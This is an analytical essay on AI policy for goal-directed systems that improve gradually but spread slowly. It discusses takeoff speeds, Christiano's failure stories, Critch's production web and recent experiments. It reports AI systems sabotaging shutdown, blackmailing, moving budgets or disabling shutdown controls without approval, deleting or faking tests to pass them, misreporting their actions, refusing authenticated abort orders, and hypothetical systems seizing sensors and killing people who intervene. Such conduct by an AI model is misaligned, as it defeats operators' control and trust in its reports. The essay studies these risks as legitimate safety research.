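# Policy for goal-directed AI that improves gradually and spreads slowly

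## The two policy packages and the case between them

Policy for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) covers what governments, companies and other institutions should do as AI systems take on more of the work and decisions that people handle now. In 2025 and 2026, much of the debate was between two camps, each with a package of measures based on how it expected AI to develop. One camp expects autonomous systems to arrive soon and wants to stop or tightly restrict their development. The other expects useful tools that take decades to spread, and wants society to get better at coping with problems when they occur. Neither camp designed its measures for AI systems that pursue goals but improve gradually and take decades to become part of ordinary life.

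The case for stopping rests on the superintelligence view, which holds that AI may soon far exceed human ability, act autonomously and escape control. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a stark version in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate between two AI safety researchers who disagree about how abruptly powerful AI will arrive. He expects the world economy to grow at about its usual rate until, quite suddenly, a powerful system kills everyone. He also expects that developers who notice trouble in an earlier system and stop to repair it will fail, and that if they hold back, somebody else will go ahead. If he is right, it makes little sense to wait for evidence of harm, and one cautious company protects nobody. The measures that fit these premises are a halt and nonproliferation. A halt is an enforced stop to the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) above a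 set limit. Nonproliferation means preventing harm by restricting who can build or obtain capable AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, set out the opposing position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology whose effects will unfold over decades, and that people can keep it under control without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. In their view, benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use, which gives firms, regulators and professions many points at which to step in. Their policy package centres on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm wherever it starts. It also includes efforts to reduce uncertainty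 and to help institutions adopt AI well. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures aimed at superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they also reject policies that others have based on a comparison between nuclear weapons and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do).

The camps disagree about what kind of system AI is and how fast it spreads. A goal-directed system, or agent, chooses actions over many steps to bring about an outcome, and works around obstacles. It need not be conscious. A program that translates a letter is a tool, while a program told to get a company's website running again is goal-directed if it tries one repair, finds that it lacks a password and looks for another way in. AI could be a tool or an agent, and could spread quickly or slowly, which gives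 four combinations.

| | Fast spread (a few years or less) | Slow spread (decades) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Sudden disruption by systems that people direct, such as rapid job loss | Normal-technology view: resilience and wider adoption |
| Goal-directed system | Superintelligence view: halt or nonproliferation | Mixed case: capable agents in a world that takes them up slowly |

Both camps fit their cells a little awkwardly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect systems far more advanced than those of 2025, and they expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling them. They belong in the upper row, even though they do not predict that AI will stay passive, because they claim people can keep such systems as tools by fairly ordinary means. Yudkowsky's argument hardly depends on adoption, because the dangerous system extends its own reach. In his account, few firms have bought anything remarkable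 before the end comes. He is concerned with how fast AI's capabilities and their effects grow, rather than how fast hospitals and factories change how they work.

### Three speeds in one word

"Slow" can describe at least three processes in AI, which can happen at different speeds. Capability growth is improvement in the best systems. Deployment is making a capability available to users. Diffusion is the longer process in which people, firms and institutions adopt a capability and reorganise around it.

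Narayanan and Kapoor divide the chain more finely, into invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption (one person's or one firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the social process through which adoption rises). They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

People often mistake deployment, which is now almost instantaneous, for diffusion. A developer can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of users in a day, but many of them may not use it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these models came to OpenAI's ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But the guide also reports that use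 rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the kind of model automatically. Part of the barrier was a menu that people ignored, and a design change removed it without users having to learn new habits.

Other barriers are harder to remove. Electric dynamos were widely used but did not show up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed working practices and hiring. Where mistakes can do serious harm, caution adds to the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most still relied on simple methods decades old. They also describe a failure that gives hospitals good reason to adopt new tools slowly. A product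 from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on doctors having already spotted the illness.

Researchers disagree about how slowly generative AI, which produces text and images, has spread. One survey found that 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024, a faster start than the personal computer had. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay counters that people used it in between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that the personal computer is the wrong comparison, that search engines, social media and smartphones took years rather than decades to spread, and that surveys of adults miss the companies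 that build AI into their software. The objection about surveys is reasonable, since a company can run an agent around the clock without any adult reporting that they used it. But it does not show that firms are reorganising faster, which is what the electricity comparison is about.

### What a slow takeoff requires

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group, describes it more loosely as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. It lists the three speeds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in *Superintelligence*: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Bostrom measured takeoff by the time AI takes to get from one level of ability to another. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, he thought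 a slow takeoff was reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate and to work out how to align AI with human intentions.

In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a different definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. This measures economic growth rather than the ability of AI systems. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed", which is how quickly AI improves around the human level, from "impact takeoff speed", which is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows.

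Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be much faster than recent economic growth. If world output doubles in four years at a steady annual growth rate g, then (1 + g)⁴ = 2, so g is about 19%. World output has lately grown at something like 3% a year, and at that rate it doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.03, or roughly 23 years. Over four years, a slow takeoff would add 100% to world output, about eight times the 12.6% added by growth at 3% a year.

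Growth of 19% a year would require AI systems to be at work in factories, clinics, farms, ports and building sites across much of the world, not just impressive demonstrations from a few laboratories. The businesses around those systems would also have to have changed enough to benefit from them. A slow takeoff in this sense therefore needs very fast diffusion. Christiano acknowledged this, writing that a slow takeoff seems to mean that AI "has a larger impact on the world, sooner". Yudkowsky replied that "sooner" is misleading, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later in calendar time. They expect those effects early only relative to the arrival of superintelligence.

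Yudkowsky also doubted that intermediate AI systems could get past regulation and reluctance quickly enough to double the economy in four years. He gave the example of vaccines. Scientists could already design one in a day, and the rest of the time went on bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. His view of the obstacles to adoption seems very similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's, but unlike them, he thinks a sufficiently capable system would eventually bypass those obstacles.

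*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI may improve steadily for years while remaining a small part of economic output, then overtake everything else within a short time. Christiano answered in the comments with a simple model in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so that world output is the sum of AI and human output, and AI's output triples every year. If human output is 1 unit, the first one-year doubling comes when AI's output rises from 1 unit to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced 1/81 of a unit and the total was about 1.01. The rise from 1.01 to 2, plus a little ordinary growth in human output, makes a four-year doubling that finishes just before the one-year doubling begins. Tripling each year is therefore roughly the border between a slow takeoff and a fast one, with faster growth counting as fast.

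Christiano judged that AI's output was growing faster than threefold, though he expected the need for people and AI to work together to slow things down. He put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at 40 to 50%, up from 30% in 2018, with nearly all of that probability close to the border between fast and slow. The model helps show how the definition works, but it starts from AI's growing output, and slow diffusion would limit how fast that output can grow.

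The mixed case falls outside Christiano's scheme. Suppose AI raises world growth from 3% to 5% a year and keeps it there for decades. Output then doubles about every 14 years, so no four-year or one-year doubling occurs. The same world might still have years in which powerful intermediate systems are in use, which is "slow takeoff" in the plainer sense, measured by AI's ability.

So a failure scenario written for a slow takeoff does not automatically apply when AI spreads slowly. A scenario in which people can no longer switch AI off because the whole economy depends on it presupposes deep and widespread adoption, so it has to be tested again where adoption takes decades. But a scenario in which one system behaves well while its operators are watching and badly afterwards may require only a single deployment.

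### Whether the mixed case is coherent

Narayanan and Kapoor have given reasons both for and against taking the mixed case seriously. In their September 2025 guide, they compare their view with AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. They write that the two views rest on very different accounts of how technology affects society, and that anyone who mixes them risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Later in the guide, they divide their case into two sets of arguments. The economic arguments are that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety arguments are that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this does not look particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. They say the two sets overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one while rejecting or remaining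 undecided about the other.

Someone who accepts the economic arguments but doubts the safety arguments ends up with the mixed case. The two passages are compatible if the warning is against compromising between the two views, for example by delaying each event in AI 2027 by ten years. That would keep the scenario's conclusions while discarding the causes that produce them. Believing both that institutions change slowly and that agents are hard to control is not such a compromise, because the claims are about different things.

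Narayanan and Kapoor say, though, that their two sets of arguments are separable only for readers who accept a few basic premises, notably that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on its definition. Someone who expects AI to go far beyond human ability does not accept that premise, so they cannot rely on this concession. The mixed case requires capable, goal-directed systems, but no position on whether vastly superhuman ones will follow.

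*AI is Not Normal Technology* already comes close to this position. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be entirely right about diffusion but denies that this makes AI normal, because slow adoption is a fact about institutions and reveals little about the technology they are adopting. The concession is partial, since the essay expects gradual effects only "at first". The essay also challenges one of Narayanan and Kapoor's safety arguments, that a system will prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. It cites the American armed forces, which already use AI widely, and the Pentagon's request to use a frontier model from the developer Anthropic for all lawful purposes. These examples suggest that a few institutions may hand over a great deal to AI early even when average adoption is low, though they do not show that diffusion is fast.

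Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, disputes the combination on economic grounds. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that lack the abilities most jobs require. He compares adopting AI with hiring people, which firms do all the time even though good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones and newcomers need months to settle in. An AI with human-like ability could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and the firm could run more copies once one had proved itself, so such workers would spread very quickly. If Patel is right, slow diffusion is a sign of limited capability, and the mixed case ends soon after the systems become good enough.

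Patel raised the question with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei argued that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast, and that a developer still has a lot of selling to do. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that many bottlenecks are beyond the control of any worker, human or AI. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the evident cost, for reasons other than a shortage of clever staff.

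Even on Patel's assumptions, the mixed case may hold for another 5 to 10 years. He thinks AI may need that long to reach the human level on his test for human-like ability, which is learning on the job across hundreds of small and varied tasks. A system that fails this test could still pursue a goal through many steps on a computer network, so agents could be capable enough to do damage while still too limited to replace an office worker.

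Goal-directedness itself raises a deeper difficulty. Obstacles such as licences, procurement rules, liability and habit slow diffusion, and a goal-directed system is by definition one that works around obstacles. Yudkowsky's remark about bypassing bureaucracy expresses this worry. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their answer addresses self-improvement but not persuasion, deception or unauthorised access. Still, an agent that gets into a hospital's computers has gained reach without making the hospital reorganise its wards around AI, so diffusion has not occurred. The mixed case survives the objection, but slow diffusion then protects only against harms that depend on adoption.

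Gradual improvement may give less warning than it seems to. Yudkowsky points out that a system that can hide 95% of what its actions mean, and knows the rest would give it away, has a motive to do nothing. A slightly better system that could hide everything would act, so a small gain in ability could cause a sudden change in behaviour. This is a thought experiment, not evidence that any system reasons this way, but it shows that slow progress doesn't guarantee a series of small accidents that teach people what to fix.

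By July 2026, Narayanan had stated more clearly where his own framework might fail. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended it as correct unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He also described people as choosing a camp or a place on a spectrum between the camps, a less rigid division than the guide's two self-contained worldviews. Agreement on policy measures may matter more than agreement on a worldview. The guide made that point, and Narayanan and Kapoor followed it in November 2025 with an essay written jointly with AI 2027 authors.

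### Three questions for every case

If the mixed case is coherent, knowing the label on a worldview doesn't help much in choosing policies, and each harm has to be examined separately. Some harms depend on AI spreading quickly. Mass unemployment within a few years is one, because it can happen only if employers everywhere adopt AI at about the same time. A break-in by a single agent could happen even if AI spreads slowly.

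AI can contribute to serious harm without having goals of its own. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of biological weapons, where AI only has to lower the skill needed to design and make a pathogen, and a human supplies the intention. This harm does not require AI to spread quickly either, so slow diffusion and good control of agents would both do little to prevent it.

Which measures act in time depends on where a harm first occurs in the chain from invention to diffusion. Rules for employers or hospitals can take years to write and still be in place before most of the adoption they govern. They come too late for harm done on the first day of deployment, and they do not cover an agent that causes trouble inside its developer's own network before it reaches customers. A halt would act early enough in all these cases, but it would also stop systems that would have done no harm.

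## Christiano's account of failure under gradual progress

A year after proposing his growth-based definition of a slow takeoff, Paul Christiano published an online post, *What failure looks like* (2019), about how AI could go badly wrong without a sudden leap in ability. In Part I, AI systems become extremely good at optimizing measures that only roughly track what people want. In Part II, some AI systems seek influence, behave well as long as that helps them, and then fail together during a crisis. Christiano thought these would be the most important problems if developers failed at intent alignment, which means building AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

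Christiano didn't think this kind of failure was the most likely future. In the discussion under the post, he said that in his median outcome people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He wanted to show what failure would look like under "business as usual", so that readers could separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about things that would make it worse, such as war or a fast takeoff. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 to 20% worse in expectation. That figure allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. He thought the loss from complete failure would be close to 100%.

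### Part I: measurable goals

Trial and error works well when someone can measure success quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep whichever ones work. This method is much harder to use to help Bob decide whether he ought to vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the advice was good. Christiano lists other such pairs, including reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their real control over resources. He expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two goals in each pair, because it can search through far more strategies than people could try.

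Policing is one example of how the drift might happen. A city can't easily measure justice, so it rewards an automated system for reducing complaints and making residents report that they feel secure. At first, the system might do this by preventing crime. Once it has made the easy improvements, it could get further by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and intimidating people. Similarly, companies pursuing profit could end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and advisers could convince investors that their money is changing the world when it isn't.

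People would notice some of this and respond with better measurements and bans on particular abuses. Christiano thinks these repairs would work for a while, but the economy would eventually become too complicated for people to reason about, and they would hand the repairs to AI systems that also pursue measurable goals. There might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people would be getting richer and the loss of control would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

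The post is rather abstract, but Christiano later described the same problem in more detail in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). "Outer" means that the flaw lies in what people trained the systems to achieve, rather than in any hidden goal of their own. In the story, AI runs factories and shipping, audits companies, advises investors and designs drones, and people judge it by results because they no longer understand how it works. The early failures are easy to spot. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt communications so that everything there looks fine.

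Developers respond by penalising systems for deceptions discovered later, auditing the auditors and installing so many cameras that tampering with one achieves nothing. These fixes work, but they also train the systems to avoid anything that a sensor or a later investigation would reveal. The monitoring grows until only other AI systems understand it. In the end, machines seize the sensors so that every report looks perfect, and they stop or kill the people who try to intervene. Christiano said that the story made alignment harder, and society's response more competent, than he expected.

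### Part II: influence-seeking

AI developers train a system by trying out huge numbers of variations and keeping those that score well. As systems come to understand the world better, some variations may be influence-seeking, meaning that they gain or keep resources, access or authority because these help with almost any goal. Such a system would score well in training, since good scores lead people to use and trust it. Developers therefore couldn't use the scores to tell it apart from a system that does what they intended.

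Christiano was unsure how often influence-seeking would appear. Influence is useful for many different goals, and few goals match the intended one, which suggests that influence-seeking could be common. But developers build systems by gradually modifying successful ones, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to be useful. He still found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

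Testing could make the problem harder to find. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem helpful and straightforward, seeming helpful and straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. Occasional disasters would still happen, such as an automated company running off with the money, or a police system seizing resources to avoid being shut down. But if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify expensive precautions.

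Eventually, society depends on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail at once. Influence-seeking systems that behaved well because they benefited from it no longer have that reason. He expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, the disruption puts others in situations unlike anything in their training, and those fail too. Afterwards, people can't get rid of the influence-seeking systems that remain. In a less dramatic version, military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

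Much of this cascade could happen without influence-seeking. Many unreliable systems could fail together when conditions change, even if none of them had goals. Goals would affect the timing, because influence-seeking systems would have the most reason to stop cooperating when people are least able to respond. Goals would also make recovery harder, because such systems would resist repair.

One reader of the post objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. All the world's leaders could stage coups at the same time, but nobody expects it. Another reader replied that this kind of failure doesn't need much coordination, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power. Whether such a group could succeed seems to depend on how powerful each system is. Systems that each had the power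 of a company would struggle to overthrow everyone else, while systems with the power of countries could do it far more easily.

### Which steps survive slow diffusion

Parts I and II make different assumptions about how much people delegate, how quickly the world changes and what the systems pursue.

| | Part I: measurable goals | Part II: influence-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | AI makes many of the important decisions in business and government, and also corrects its own mistakes | Essential institutions can't function without AI |
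| Speed | The world changes faster than people can understand it | Dependence grows before anyone finds and removes the influence-seeking systems |
| Goals | Systems pursue the measurable goals that people gave them | Some systems pursue goals for which influence is useful |

Christiano wrote in the 2019 post that both problems are worse when progress is fast, though he was scared even of a world with several years to prepare. He thought that with a fast enough takeoff, the same basic problems would occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. He said in the discussion that the period described in Part I might be brief, with full loss of control perhaps about a year later. The 2021 story covers roughly three years of rapid change. He called the story "significantly less scary" if takeoff is much slower, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems.

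If adoption takes decades, Part I's argument is much weaker. Institutions would still chase measurable goals, as they already do. But the 2021 story also depends on new industrial centres, automated factories that make parts for other automated factories, and an army that its own commanders don't understand, all of which require AI to spread widely. If that takes 30 years, auditors, courts and regulators have many chances to discover that a measurement no longer means what it used to. For much of that time, hospitals and police forces would also still employ people who remember how to work without AI.

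Competition would put less pressure on countries too. If AI raised growth from 3% to 5% a year, as in the earlier mixed-case example, a country that held back for ten years would have an economy about 17% smaller than it could have been. If output instead kept doubling every four years, the same delay would leave the country with less than a quarter of the output it could have had. A government could plausibly accept the smaller loss to investigate a problem. It might still refuse if the technology had military uses, since a lead in weapons doesn't require AI to spread through the whole economy.

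More time only helps if people can still see what is going wrong, and AI might not keep spreading slowly. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano pointed out that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI may come to do this work too. A company could then introduce AI into a new area without any of its staff learning much about the system or the area. This would remove one obstacle that slows adoption and one way people find mistakes.

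Slow diffusion weakens Part II less than Part I. Training takes place inside an AI company, so an influence-seeking system could emerge and pass its tests while most firms still barely use AI. Society would take longer to become so dependent on AI that it couldn't recover from a failure. A country could cope if a tenth of its hospitals lost their AI systems, but AI failures in a payments network, an electricity grid and a military command might together cause a national emergency, even if few other institutions used AI. Slow progress gives researchers more years to look for influence-seeking, but it also means more generations of models, each of which could become influence-seeking in training.

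### A hundred institutions and one model

An example with invented numbers shows why the number of suppliers matters. Suppose 100 institutions rely on AI, and each has a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure. If the risks are independent, about one institution fails in an average year, and the other 99 can help it. The chance that all 100 fail in a given year is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 13 million.

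Suppose instead that all 100 institutions use the same model, which has a 1% chance per year of failing everywhere at once. The average is still one failure per year, since there is a 1% chance of 100 failures. But the chance of getting through 30 years without a failure is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so there is about a 26% chance that all the institutions fail together at least once. Using four independent models, with 25 institutions on each, gives a result in between.

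| Arrangement | Average failures per year | Chance over 30 years that any institution fails | Chance over 30 years that all 100 fail in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent models | 1 | Almost 100% | Practically zero |
| 4 independent models | 1 | 70% | About 1 in 3 million |
| 1 shared model | 1 | 26% | 26% |

Slow adoption reduces this risk without removing it. If institutions adopt the shared model at a steady rate over the 30 years, more than half of them will be using it after year 15. The chance of a shared failure in the remaining 15 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. After year 30, every institution faces the shared risk of 1% a year.

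A real risk probably wouldn't stay at 1%. Testing and repairs could lower it over time. But if Part II is right, it would rise as institutions became more dependent on AI, because influence-seeking systems would have more to gain by failing. Models from different companies also may not be fully independent, since developers could use similar data and training methods.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Economists have written a great deal about principal-agent problems, which arise when one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to do something but can't see everything the agent knows or does. Agents can use this advantage to earn more than they otherwise would, and economists call the extra earnings "agency rents". Hanson finds it plausible that principals' losses to agents grow roughly in proportion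 to the value of the work. If AI made people's activities twice as valuable, they might lose twice as much to their agents and still be much better off.

Hanson took Christiano to be claiming that the losses would grow so much faster than the benefits that people would end up catastrophically worse off. He knew of no support for this in the literature. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet the rents in these models tend to be modest. Hanson suspected that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom would do better with more capable advisers. He thought that anyone who believes AI is radically different should have to argue for it, and that it makes little sense to work on the problem so long before the details are known.

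Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, mentions two child monarchs who lost their thrones. Edward V of England's protector deposed him and became Richard III, and the main administrator of a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya (in what is now Thailand) deposed him after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists study situations in which strong institutions punish serious betrayal, so Hanson has to assume that institutions could also restrain powerful AI. A commenter noted that Armstrong had picked out the failures. Testing Hanson's point would require knowing whether child rulers lose their thrones more often than adults do.

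Christiano answers in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) that his story doesn't require unusually high rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer as a group, and humans would then have a competitor for the first time. He compares this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People could therefore become wealthier while losing their share of influence over the future, and the worst losses would come later, outside the principal-agent relationship that economists model.

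Carlier and Davidson also doubted that the existing models apply to AI. They searched for models in which the agent can reason better than the principal and found only two. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent and that courts will enforce contracts. Hanson replied in the comments that people can make this sort of complaint about any theory, and that those who think economists have overlooked something important should build models that show it.

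Slow diffusion strengthens Hanson's argument, because courts, auditors and rival firms would stay strong for longer. But Hanson also lists conditions that make agency problems worse, including hidden information and agents that can easily coordinate. A hundred copies of one model might act alike without communicating. So the literature he relies on gives some reason to worry about shared suppliers, even if it gives little reason to worry about smart agents in general.

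More recent work applies the economics of agency directly to AI. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines it with the law of agency. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies it to groups in which one AI agent gives tasks to others. The supervising agent can lack information the others have, so the principal-agent problem can also arise between AI agents.

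### Experiments on influence-seeking

Some of the best-known experiments are hard to interpret. Researchers have reported that models sabotaged attempts to shut them down and resorted to blackmail in fictional company scenarios. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a later analysis that attributes much of the shutdown result to ambiguous instructions. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) adds that Anthropic, which ran the blackmail experiment, hasn't observed this behaviour in practice. It also reports that researchers at Palisade, who studied shutdown, suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding may be partly responsible for the sabotage.

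To see whether training has this effect, researchers need to test a model repeatedly during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) did this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* with OLMo-3-7B-Think, a fairly small language model. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check confirms its answer. Before this stage, the model showed behaviour such as self-preservation, deception or resource acquisition in 25.0% of cases on a test called InstrumentalEval. The rate rose to 46.1% near step 200 of the training and then fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a larger version, it fell from 35.53% at the start to 22.37% at the end.

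These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily strengthens influence-seeking, at least in this family of models. They also show that influence-seeking can nearly double during training, so developers who stopped at the wrong time could release a worse model. The low final score is harder to interpret because, on Christiano's account, a sophisticated influence-seeking system would also score low at the end, though a model this small may not be capable of that.

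Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten finished models on seven realistic office and computing tasks. In each task, the model could follow an official procedure or take a shortcut, such as moving another team's budget without approval or disabling a shutdown control. The researchers ran eight versions of each task three times per model, for a total of 1,680 trials. The models took the shortcut in 86 trials (5.1%). They took it in 4 of 210 trials when the official procedure was available and the shortcut was forbidden, but in 37 of 210 when the official procedure was blocked. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference.

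Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In one task where the official route failed, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, though some models misdescribed what they had done. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck reduced the number of trials with shortcuts from 13 of 18 to 4.

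In another experiment, *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), seven models looked after a Linux computer. They completed 2,800 tasks, some under a warning that the system would be terminated if it failed too many tests. An AI judge flagged 51 tasks (1.82%) for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed in 40 of those cases. After correction, the rates per model ranged from zero to 5.56%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, which the researchers attributed partly to confusion because the model kept starting tasks that nobody had assigned. The threat of termination on its own didn't raise the overall rate.

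Azarm and colleagues found more support for Part I than for Part II. After 15 turns of trying to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that tested its work. GPT-5-mini couldn't build a database program, so it made a fake one that gave the answers needed to pass the tests. Both models improved their measured results without doing the job, and neither needed a long-term goal to do so.

The experiment also produced a mild version of the ignored order Christiano describes. Partway through, the researchers sent the models an alert with the correct security code, telling them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Both treated the message as a possible forgery, which is reasonable for a system that has to deal with impostors, and the researchers didn't count the refusals as power-seeking. But in a real emergency,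 such a refusal would still leave the system running against its operator's orders.

Both experiments used short computer tasks in which a model could not gain lasting control. They suggest that recent models seldom seek power when an honest route is available, but they can't show what a more capable model would do after years of running an institution.

### Policies the story supports

Alignment research is the earliest intervention, because influence-seeking would begin in training. The OLMo results suggest that developers should test models at many points during training as well as at the end. Christiano also thought it might help to avoid training a whole system only on its final results (end-to-end optimisation), because people would understand more of the system's reasoning. Slow progress makes this research more valuable, because developers can apply its findings to later models before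 most institutions depend on those models.

Using several suppliers protects against shared failures whether or not AI systems have goals. A regulator could limit the share of hospitals, banks or power companies that rely on any one model. It would have to check which model each product uses, since different products can run on the same one. But some institutions would have to use a model that suits them less well, and partial failures would be more common than with a single supplier, as the 70% in the illustration shows. Azarm and colleagues add that safeguards designed for one model may not work for another, so every additional supplier means more testing.

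Institutions also need to be able to work without AI, in case prevention fails. For a hospital, that could mean keeping staff who can schedule operations and check prescriptions by hand, and occasionally switching the AI off for a day to test whether they still can. Christiano warned in the 2019 post that a large effort to reduce dependence on fragile machines might be very expensive. Such an effort would probably cost least in the early years of slow adoption, while most staff still know how to do the work themselves.

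## Loss of human influence without a takeover

Some researchers think people could lose control of the economy and the state even if no AI system tried to take it. They call this gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces human participation bit by bit and human influence shrinks as a result. This differs from Part II of Christiano's account, in which some AI systems seek influence and turn on people in a crisis. Because gradual disempowerment depends on widespread adoption, slow diffusion should affect it more than most other harms.

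### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story about ordinary companies. Researchers publish a method that combines language processing with planning, and rival technology firms use it to build management assistants. The assistants study a company's cash flows, workflows and messages, and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the assistants direct staff as well. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, so nearly every industry automates its management, sometimes including the chief executive.

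In Critch's scenario, the most automated companies close deals fastest and start to trade mainly with one another. They include materials, real estate, construction and utility companies, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can supply everything they need, so Critch calls them a production web. One company develops an assistant for engineers, which then improves the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these companies have retired all their human workers with generous packages.

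Customers enjoy cheap and plentiful goods. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or just keep them content. Competition law doesn't stop them, because its test is whether consumers benefit, and they clearly do. By the time everyone agrees that the companies have the wrong objectives, people rely on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

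Critch then changes the details, but the story ends the same way each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose significance. Each version shows what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to recover from interruptions and doesn't depend on who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front.

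The process in the production web is competition to produce more. Aligning one AI system or closing one company wouldn't stop it, because a competitor would fill the gap. Critch still wants AI systems to have strong preferences against pushing people aside, but he also wants to reduce competitive pressure and find ways for companies to cooperate. He adds a version that takes about two years, and thinks such processes can arise whether AI develops quickly or slowly. The story is therefore relevant to the mixed case.

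### Would aligned assistants warn their users?

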